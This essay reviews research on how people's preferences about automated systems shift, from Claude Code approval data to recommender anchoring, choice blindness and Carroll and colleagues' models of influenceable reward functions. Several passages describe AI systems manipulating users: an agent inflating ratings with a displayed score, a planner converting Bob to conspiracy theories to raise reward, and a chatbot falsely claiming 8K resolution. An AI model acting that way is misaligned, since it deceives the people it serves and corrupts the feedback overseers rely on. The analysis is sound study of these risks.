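The aversion weakens when people can correct the machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use the model, compared with 32% when they had to leave its forecasts unchanged. Participants who chose the adjustable forecasts moved them by only 4.7 percentiles on average.

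How much people could adjust the model hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5, and 68% by 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to fix a forecast that is off by 17.5, so people seem to have a procedural preference for having a say in the result, beyond any improvement in accuracy.

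These participants had only read about the model's errors. In the last experiment, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts and learned how far off those forecasts had been before deciding how to make ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% then chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged. So people who had some control at first were more willing to give it up later, though the most popular choice in every group was to use the model and keep the ability to adjust it.

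Control may not be the only reason for the difference. People who could adjust the forecasts had to enter their own, which may have taught them how hard the task was, while the others only looked at the model's forecasts. People who made adjustments also shared responsibility for the errors, so they had less reason to blame the model.

People can also come to prefer an agent that makes frequent mistakes if it corrects them quickly. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 196 people clear tasks from a screen with three virtual robots. One kept to its original plan unless that became unworkable, one revised its plan after the person reached a goal, and one predicted the goal while the person was still moving. The predictions were always right for half the participants, but for the other half the robot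 had the wrong goal about 27% of the time.

Participants completed 45 rounds and, after every nine, named the robot they most liked working with. The predicting robot was the favourite in both groups, and the preference for it grew over the rounds. Despite its errors, it finished about half a second faster than the robot that waited. A wrong guess did little harm because the robot kept updating it, whereas a bad forecast in the other experiments could cost people money.

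The growing preference for the predicting robot may only mean that people got better at telling the robots apart. Suppose everyone who can tell them apart prefers the predicting robot, and everyone else picks one of the three at random. If half can tell them apart, the predicting robot gets 50% + 50%/3, or 67% of the votes. If 80% can, it gets 87%. Its share would rise by 20 points even though nobody changed what they want from a robot.

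### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows people who use an agent every day, which none of these experiments did. The agent is Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software. At the time of the analysis, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approval instead, and they could interrupt the agent at any point.

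| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. If they had simply come to trust the agent more, we might expect them to do less of both. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

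The shared folder shows why this can make sense. Suppose the agent makes 40 changes, each question costs the owner 1 point, and each mistake that gets through costs 10. Approving every change catches all mistakes. Watching costs 5 points of attention and catches half of them. If p is the chance of a mistake in each change, the expected costs are:

- approve every change: 40
- watch and interrupt: 5 + 40 × p × 0.5 × 10 = 5 + 200p
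- leave the agent alone: 40 × p × 10 = 400p

| Expected chance of a mistake | Approve every change | Watch and interrupt | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 1% | 40 | 7 | 4 |

An owner who expects mistakes in a fifth of the agent's changes should approve each change, and then has little reason to interrupt. If they come to expect mistakes in only a tenth, they should switch to watching the agent work, and will interrupt more than before. They should stop watching only when they expect very few mistakes. These cases differ only in what the owner believes about the agent.

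People who turn on auto-approval may interrupt an agent more often and still intervene less in total, because they no longer stop it by refusing permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse 3% of permission requests. If five actions in a turn need permission and each has a 3% chance of refusal, the user will refuse at least one in 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵).

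People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. Claude, the model that runs the agent, classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, people were adding missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, people were changing their requirements partway through the task.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

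The figures for experienced users come from people who started sessions unusually often. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person would have to average about five a day.

People who reach 750 sessions with an agent may have wanted it to act more independently from the start. Suppose three quarters of new users are occasional users who auto-approve 12% of their sessions, and the rest are enthusiasts who auto-approve 44%. The average for new users is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 44% = 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 44%. This would reproduce the published pattern without anyone changing how they supervise.

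Knowledge of the task could produce a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an expert's instruction typically led to 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. If experts are also more likely to keep using the agent, they will make up a larger share of experienced users. That they are more likely to do so is a guess, because the analysis rated people's expertise in a given task, not how long they had used the agent.

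Other things change as people gain experience. They may take on harder tasks, which Anthropic says would need more human input. They may also discover settings they would have used from the start if they had known about them. And a person's 750th session comes months after their first, by which time the product may have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

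Researchers could take people who reached 750 sessions and compare their first 50 sessions with their later ones. This would remove the bias that arises if people who keep using the product differ from those who stop, but it would not separate the effect of experience from that of a better product. To do that, researchers could compare new and experienced users in the same week on similar tasks, although those two groups might again contain different kinds of people.

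### Approving without reading

Newer figures suggest that many people keep approving permission requests after they stop checking them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. In June, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Most requests probably concern routine commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was using the results to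 argue for replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, the decline is consistent with what the owner of the shared folder did, who also stopped reading the requests partway through.

Someone in that position may turn on auto-approval because they trust the agent more, or only because they recognize that their approvals had stopped protecting anything. They may also have expected to read every request and found that they don't. Usage data would show the same change of setting whatever the reason.

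The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still pay attention to decisions about what the agent will do. In the expertise analysis, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. A plan is also easier to judge than a long series of commands, and rejecting a plan before work begins wastes less effort.

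Usage data will now be harder to interpret, because Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. A person whose agent works without asking them first may have chosen this, or may never have changed the setting.

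## Preferences moved by the system: recommender ratings and robots that lead

A default setting can change what people do without changing what they want, but some systems may also influence what they want, or at least what they say they want. A score on a screen can affect how highly someone rates the programme they have just watched, and a robot that keeps heading for one object can lead the person steering it to stop asking for another. In most of the earlier cases, people changed their answers because they learned or noticed something during a run, whereas here the system itself may be pushing them towards a particular answer.

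### Ratings that drift towards a displayed score

Recommender systems predict how much a person will like a film or a product, typically from that person's past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Some display the prediction while people enter their own rating. One question behind the experiments in *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) was whether a system could make someone rate a bad film as good, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. The paper found that people tend to rate towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it is accurate, but that they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

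In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues measured the effect in three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before or after the episode, most of them read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random.

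| When people saw the score, and its apparent source | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching, from a working system | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching, from a working system | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, from a system in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no score gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The 0.70-star difference in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of one sentence on a screen.

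The score had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, so it probably influenced them as they formed their answer, rather than changing how much they enjoyed watching. This fits Slovic's view that people build preferences when asked for them, but it also means the ratings may have moved without any lasting change in how much people liked the comedy. The experiment had no delayed follow-up to test this.

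When the researchers described the system as in early development, the difference shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people respond to how reliable a system seems. That is plausible, but finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The test results imply a standard error of about 0.35 for the 0.45-star gap between them, so chance could easily account for it.

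The second experiment used real predictions. A recommender chose a programme for each of 197 people, usually one it expected them to rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some people saw the true prediction, some saw a number 1.5 stars higher or lower, and some saw no prediction.

| Displayed prediction | Average rating minus the true prediction |
|---|---|
| 1.5 stars too high | +0.40 |
| Accurate | +0.13 |
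| None | +0.14 |
| 1.5 stars too low | −0.12 |

The distorted predictions moved people's ratings in both directions, and the gap between the high and low groups was 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing an accurate prediction made no difference.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers raised or lowered the displayed predictions by half a star to a star and a half. On average, each star of distortion moved ratings by about 0.35 stars, but the correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

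Recommenders also learn from the ratings they influence. Suppose a person would give a comedy 3 stars without the system's influence, and a faulty system always displays one star more than their last rating. If the display changes only the rating they give, and not how much they like the comedy, their successive ratings will be 3.35, 3.47 and 3.52, levelling off at about 3.54. If they instead come to like the comedy as much as their last rating indicated, their ratings will rise by 0.35 stars each time until they reach the top of the scale. Showing a person only one biased score per programme can't reveal which would happen.

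Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numbers did, although no display removed the bias completely. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, the effect is partly, but not entirely, due to the prediction and the answer using the same scale.

ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk at a research institute in Rotterdam, reports that displayed recommendations influence how much people are willing to pay, as well as their star ratings.

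### Suggestions that bring out a missing preference

A display can also change people's answers by reminding them of something they care about. In example-critiquing, a search tool shows people a few options, and they say what is wrong with them ("too far from the university"). The tool adds each criticism to its model of what they want and searches again. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) improved the method by also showing options that are not currently the best match but would be if the person had one more preference.

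They give the example of a student who tells the tool only that she wants a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. Four of the available options are:

| Option | Rent in Swiss francs | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
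| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |

A tool that goes only by rent would show her option 1, then option 2. The improved tool also asks how likely each option is to become the best once she adds a preference. It assumes a 50% chance that she cares about each attribute she hasn't mentioned. If she cares about furniture, there is a 50% chance that she wants none, which would put option 4 ahead of both cheaper ones. Furniture therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The type of accommodation contributes the same, and distance contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The chance that at least one of them makes option 4 the best is:

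1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.49

The chance for option 2 is only 0.125, because it differs from option 1 only in its higher rent and longer journey. The tool therefore suggests option 4, which the student would want most if she thought of everything.

Direct questions could have led her away from it. If the tool had begun by asking what type of accommodation she wanted, she might have answered "apartment" because apartments are often unfurnished. The tool would then have favoured option 3 because of a preference she doesn't have.

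Viappiani and colleagues tested the method on a student housing website. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who saw only the best matches.

In a supervised study, 40 students searched once with suggestions and once without, then went through all 100 listings and said which was best. Of those who began without suggestions, 45% found their best option in the first search, and 80% had found it after a second search with suggestions. Practice could explain some of that improvement. But of those who began with suggestions, 72% found their best option in the first search, and the share fell to 67% when they searched again without suggestions. Comparing only the first searches (72% against 45%) removes the effect of practice, though with about 20 people in each group, the difference could still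 be due to chance.

Reviewing every listing gave the researchers an independent check, missing from the rating experiments, on whether people ended up with what they wanted. It approximates an informed preference, meaning the preference a person would have after seeing the relevant options and their consequences.

The check matters because suggestions also led some students to spend more. Among those who began without suggestions, the average rent of the chosen option rose from 587 to 613 francs after they saw some. Viappiani and colleagues treat willingness to pay more as a sign of satisfaction, but higher rents would also benefit a letting agency on commission, and they don't show by themselves whether the students were better off. The review of all the listings is better evidence because students could drop a suggested option after seeing the rest. But they had already chosen it by then,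 and choosing something probably makes people like it a little more.

These studies all concern which item people pick or how much they like it, so applying them to how an agent does a task is an inference. An agent could show the owner of the shared folder a predicted satisfaction score of 4.5 next to the box for rating its work, which might raise the rating without giving the owner any information. It could also show a second way of tidying the folder that leaves every link intact, which might remind the owner that links matter. People may be easier to sway about methods than about comedies, because they have often thought less about methods.

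### Reasons for choices people did not make

Some experimenters have changed what people believe they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

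People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). The figure rose to at most 26% when the researchers included everyone who claimed to have noticed by the end. People were no better at detecting swaps between faces that looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

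People's explanations are weaker evidence about their preferences than they seem, because people can fluently explain a choice they never made. Asking for explanations, as Keswani and colleagues recommended, may still help.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether secretly swapping people's choices affects what they choose later. Forty people chose between pairs of faces, and for three of the choices the experimenter passed off the rejected face as the chosen one. They then chose again from the same pairs, with no swaps. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time for ordinary pairs but only 57% of the time for swapped ones. At the end they rated every face separately from 1 to 10. Faces they had originally rejected scored 5.2 if they had been swapped in and 4.6 if not.

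This design avoids the artefact that Chen and Risen identified. The researchers decided at random which choices to reverse, so people's existing tastes could not have determined which rejected faces they believed they had chosen. People may still have repeated the choices they remembered in order to look consistent. The separate ratings at the end make this less likely but don't rule it out.

When people had not noticed a swap, they returned to their original choice 44% of the time, compared with 83% when they had. Strength of preference probably explains part of this difference, because people who strongly preferred one face would be more likely both to notice the swap and to choose that face again.

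Johansson and colleagues cite similar results for the taste of jam and the smell of tea in a supermarket, moral judgments on hotly debated political questions, and voting intentions a week before a national election. The effect therefore doesn't seem limited to choices such as comparing strangers' faces, where most people have little at stake and we might expect their preferences to move easily.

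An agent could produce a similar effect by accident if its records were wrong. Suppose the owner of the shared folder tells the agent to move some old drafts, and the agent logs a request to rename them. The owner may accept the log and ask for renaming next time. None of these experiments tested instructions to an agent, but they give a reason to keep the owner's original words alongside the agent's summary.

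### A robot that heads for the other bottle

The experiment closest to procedural preferences comes from robotics. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues had 51 people use a joystick to direct a robot arm clearing two bottles from a table. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle the robot should take first. The researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice.

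This was meant to imitate a case where a robot has information that the person lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy. In fact, the bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the "better" one was whichever the participant had not picked. Participants used the joystick to indicate what they wanted, but the robot's software controlled how the arm moved.

Each person did the task three times with one of three versions of the robot:

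| Version | People | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 17 | Helped the person reach the bottle they were steering towards |
| Adaptive | 16 | Headed for the other bottle if it expected the person to switch, and otherwise did as they wished |
| Fixed | 18 | Always went to the other bottle |

The adaptive robot relied on a model of how people react to disagreement. Each person has an adaptability between 0 and 1, which is the chance that they will switch if they are certain that the robot is heading for the other bottle. If they are less certain, the chance is lower:

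chance of switching = adaptability × belief that the robot is heading for the other bottle

Someone with an adaptability of 0.75 who is 80% sure of the robot's direction will switch with a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the robot moves straight ahead between the bottles and the person thinks it is equally likely to be heading for either one, the probability is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The robot can therefore make a switch more likely by making its direction obvious.

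The robot doesn't know a person's adaptability in advance, so it has to estimate it from how they use the joystick. It considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts by giving each a 20% chance, then heads unmistakably for the right-hand bottle while the person keeps steering left. A person with an adaptability of 1 would have switched, so the robot rules that value out. The chances of the other four become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal brings it down to 0.17. (This ignores stray joystick movements, which the robot's software allows for.)

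Whether the robot keeps going depends on how many points it can gain. The researchers gave it 11 points for reaching its own bottle and 10 for reaching the person's, and subtracted 0.32 for each step of open disagreement. Three such steps lose the robot 0.96 points, which almost cancels the one-point advantage, so disagreeing is worthwhile only with people who are likely to switch soon. If the software instead assumes that everyone has an adaptability of 1, the robot goes to its own bottle every time, as the fixed robot did.

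Twelve of the 16 people with the adaptive robot directed it at least once to the bottle they had originally passed over, while only two of the 17 people with the following robot changed bottles in any trial. A difference that large is very unlikely to be noise. Three of the 12 had switched back by the last of the three trials, and the other nine were still choosing the new bottle.

People also rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale. The adaptive robot scored 3.94 on average, significantly higher than the fixed one. The following robot scored highest, but the difference from the adaptive robot was not statistically significant. Each group was small, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

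A difference in instructions also weakens the comparison with the fixed robot. The researchers told people who used the adaptive or following robot that it had "a mind of its own" and might ignore their inputs, but they didn't tell those who used the fixed robot. Those people may have trusted their robot less partly because nobody had warned them that the joystick might have no effect.

### Why people switched bottles

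The other bottle was no better, so people who switched can't have learned that it was. They may have trusted the robot's judgment because they came to believe it had a reason for its choice. They may also have given way because the bottles were similar and insisting on their own choice wasn't worth the effort.

The warning makes both explanations more likely. A person who hears that a robot has a mind of its own may expect it to have reasons, or may conclude that resisting is pointless. Both groups heard the warning, so it can't explain the difference between the adaptive and following robots, but fewer people might have switched without it.

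In interviews afterwards, only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. This is evidence that the robot caused the change, but not that people came to prefer its bottle. The model doesn't settle this either, because its single number for adaptability would be the same for someone who found the robot convincing and someone who was tired of steering against it.

A fourth trial could have helped show whose preferences had changed. If the researchers had told everyone that the robot would now go wherever they pointed it, people who had only given way should have returned to their first choice. Those who believed that the robot had a good reason would probably have stayed with its bottle, at least until somebody told them that there was no reason. Any who still preferred it after that would be the most likely to have changed their preference.

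In their overview, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe a model in which people watch a robot's actions and their outcomes, and may change what they value to match the robot's goals. They argue that a robot with information its user lacks should sometimes guide the user towards "better ways of doing the task". They also report that mutual adaptation improved performance in other tasks, such as carrying a table with a robot, while people's trust remained comparable.

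In the bottle experiment, however, "performance" means the points that the researchers assigned to each bottle. The adaptive robot scored more than the robot that followed people's preferences because more people ended up with the bottle they had not asked for. The experiment shows that a robot can lead people away from their stated preference while keeping most of their trust, but it doesn't show that they benefited.

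### Telling influence from information

People have a reason to change their preferences when they learn something true and relevant about their options, but a displayed score can change their answers without giving them such a reason. In the second television experiment, false predictions changed people's ratings, while accurate ones did not.

One way to detect this kind of influence is to reverse the message. If a score of 4.5 raises people's ratings and a score of 1.5 lowers them, whatever the programme is like, then people are responding to the number rather than to information about the programme. Housing suggestions are probably different, because a student who wants an unfurnished studio near the university is unlikely to start wanting furniture when the tool shows her a furnished room half an hour away.

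Another test is to tell people how the system chose what it showed them. A viewer who learns that the researchers made up the 4.5 has no reason to keep a higher rating, but a student who learns that software picked out the studio can still see that it is five minutes from the university. In the bottle experiment, researchers could have told people that the robot was programmed to favour whichever bottle they had rejected, then asked them to choose again.

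A system can mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. For example, a letting agency could suggest only expensive homes and describe each of them accurately. The warehouse screen was similarly one-sided.

Some cases fall in between. The overview by Nikolaidis and colleagues mentions a robot that fails on purpose so that the person learns a better response to its actions. The failure is staged, but what the person learns from it may be true and useful. Someone who objects to deception would judge that robot differently from someone who cares only about whether people end up with accurate beliefs. (Formal tests for illegitimate influence have to settle such cases before anyone can decide which version of a preference should count.)

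The closest recent experiment with AI systems, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), repeats the choice-blindness trick. In it, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers, as raters do when developers train chatbots with human feedback. The researchers swapped four of each person's choices, and 39 people noticed none of the swaps. Some who failed to notice still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some trace of it. According to the paper, standard training with human feedback has no later step that would correct such errors.

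This shows that false records of people's preferences can go unnoticed. It doesn't show that an AI system changed what anybody wanted, because the researchers made the swaps and the result is about whether people noticed them. A direct test would have an agent tidy the same folder in one of two equally good ways and tell a random half of the owners that its method matched their preferences. A week later, researchers would reveal that the message was random and ask all the owners how they wanted the next folder done. If those who had seen the message still favoured the agent's method more than the others did, the message would have changed more than their immediate answers.

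## Which version of a preference should count

The owner of the shared folder began with "ask before every change" and ended with "ask only before deletions". When the agent starts on a second folder, it can follow only one of these rules.

The choice is often easy. If the owner had only underestimated the number of questions, the later rule fits their earlier wishes better than the earlier rule did, and only a literal reading of the first instruction favours the earlier rule. The choice is harder when the person now weighs the considerations differently, especially if the agent helped to cause that change. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through larger decisions, such as choosing a career or having children.

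### The first statement and the latest one

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

The best argument for the first statement is that people sometimes give an instruction because they expect their resolve to weaken. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at 1 pm. By 1:05 they want to stay for thirty, and by 1:31 they wish they had stopped after five. An app that logged them off after five minutes would serve the wish they hold before and after. An owner irritated by the thirtieth question may likewise tell the agent to stop asking, then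 want the rule back the next morning. The first statement also comes before the agent could influence it, whereas the robot in the bottle-clearing experiment influenced people's later choices.

But people write their first statement when they know least, and holding them to it means ignoring any real change of mind. Some decision theorists recommend making the plan that looks best now and sticking to it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) replies that a person who could plan a whole life would then have to obey the plan for good, and that it isn't clear why the "dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip. The book describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd to tell her to join the band because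 she had wanted that for longer.

Blandine's is the best case for counting the latest statement, because the person who makes it has to live with the decision. The social media example is a hard case for this rule, because the person will disown what they said at 1:05 within half an hour. With Alice, we can't tell from the request alone whether she has lapsed or changed her mind. Asking her again the next day would help, but not if the assistant had spent months wearing her down.

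### Being glad afterwards

Perhaps the preference that should count is the one people have once they know how things turned out, because they no longer have to guess. Pettigrew's hardest case for this view is Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not swap them for another. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but that seems a terrible reason not to wait.

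Pettigrew faults the reasoning for ignoring what Deborah wants now and for making the wrong comparison. He illustrates the second fault with two menus, each of which starts with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The scores are added here for illustration.

| Menu | Score for lemon sorbet afterwards | Score for chocolate ice cream afterwards | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 8 | 10 | Lemon sorbet |
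| Pill B | −10 | −8 | Chocolate ice cream |

Diners who take pill A wish they had the other dessert, while those who take pill B are glad they have theirs. The first menu is still better, because its diners enjoy their dessert (8) and the others hate theirs (−8). A company that asks users only whether they are glad its agent worked one way rather than another could therefore favor a way of working that users dislike over one they enjoy.

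### What people would want if they knew more

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton refined this idea by proposing that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want the actual person to want. The refinement matters because a fully informed owner might be an expert who enjoys managing elaborate file histories, but that expert would recommend something simpler for the real owner, who would never use them.

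Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that on such accounts a person must grasp possible ways of living imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed self may care about different things. The difficulty is greater for what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person's core values. Anyone who has had the experience already has the new values, and anyone who hasn't is missing information, so neither can judge neutrally.

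Preferences about how a task is done usually avoid this problem. An owner can watch two recordings of an agent tidying a folder without becoming a different person, so their informed preference is much easier to approximate than it would be for a decision about parenthood. But an owner may not have just one informed preference. If people construct preferences as they answer, the order in which they see the recordings could affect which one they end up with.

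Information also does little to correct adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, an owner whose agent has no setting for asking permission may come to believe that they never cared about permission, even if they know every relevant fact. One way to check is to make the setting freely available. Someone who has learned that the agent's questions are useless should leave it off, while someone who had adapted to not having it would probably turn it on. This is easier to test with software than with most of the deprivations that concern philosophers.

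### Changes that both selves accept

Another proposal is to allow only changes that the earlier and later selves would both accept. Pettigrew's Giang, for example, values seriousness but wishes he valued it slightly less, and expects that spending time with a more frivolous friend would change him. He welcomes the change in advance and will presumably be content with it afterwards. The rule is harder to defend when the earlier self opposes a valuable change. Many people who dread becoming parents would be happy parents, but the rule would let their earlier selves veto it.

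Pettigrew proposes a compromise that treats a person as a collective of selves with different values and gives each self some weight in the decision. The weight depends partly on how close a self's values are to those of the person deciding now, so a very different future self counts for less.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll and colleagues model the problem by extending a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a set of world states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every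 reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets a higher total by converting him.

Most people will side with the original Bob. The folder example is more evenly balanced. Suppose an agent has four folders to tidy, and can either ask before every change or work alone. If it works alone on the first folder, the owner stops minding and comes to enjoy being left in peace. If it asks, the owner's preference doesn't change.

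| Points per folder | Agent asks | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Owner at the start | 5 | 1 |
| Owner after the change | 2 | 8 |

The original owner prefers an agent that asks, by 20 points to 4 over the four folders. The changed owner prefers one that works alone, by 32 to 8. The agent's choice therefore depends on whose points it counts:

| Whose points count | Agent asks | Agent works alone |
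|---|---|---|
| The owner at the start | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| The owner at the time of each folder | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 + 3 × 8 = 25 |
| The owner at the end | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 8 = 32 |

When the agent asks, the owner doesn't change, so every entry in that column uses the original owner's points. In the second and third rows, the agent earns more by making the owner easier to please. It doesn't have to be programmed to manipulate anyone, because changing the owner is another way to raise the total.

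With the second method, the result also depends on the length of the job. Over two folders, asking scores 10 and working alone scores 9, but over three, working alone scores 17 and asking scores 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change. If the person's average long-run reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

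These totals assume that a point means the same to both versions of the owner. If the changed owner's points are worth only half as much, working alone scores 13 in the second row and 16 in the third, and asking always scores higher. The original Bob would have no reason to let the changed Bob's enthusiasm determine how their points compare. Pettigrew's compromise also needs a common scale. If the starting owner has weight w and the final owner has weight 1 − w, working alone is worth 4w + 32(1 − w), which exceeds 20 only when w is below about 0.43. Pettigrew gives less weight to selves with distant values, so an agent could not win simply by making the owner more and more fanatical.

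### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight things an agent could aim for when preferences change:

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at that moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
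| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have judged it at the start | Can lock in early wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, as the person would have judged it had the agent done nothing | Ignores improvements the agent could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences develop as they would without the agent | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
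| Myopic reward | The next step only | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward function considered correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Finds a policy that every reward function rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | May allow only inaction |

The paper argues that recommender systems trained to increase engagement over time resemble the first objective, and standard training with human feedback resembles the second. Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because an agent that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the person's trust later.

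Using the initial reward doesn't always remove an agent's incentive to change the person. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the agent keeps him writing because his former self would have wanted that.

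ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") formalizes the requirement that both versions of the owner agree. Suppose that without an agent the owner would tidy the folders by hand, worth 3 points each to either version, or 12 in total. Asking gives the changed owner only 8 points, and working alone gives the original owner only 4, so both policies fail. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so it would probably be the recommendation in many real situations.

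It is also strange to give the changed owner a veto, because that owner will never exist if the agent asks. But the deadlock may only arise because the agent has too few options. If it could present one list of proposed changes for approval, worth 4 points per folder to the original owner and 6 to the changed one, the totals for four folders would be 16 and 24. Both would then prefer the list to tidying by hand.

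### Feedback after simulated outcomes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where what a person wants stays the same and only their predictions are wrong. People who rate an AI system's advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can distort the guess. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

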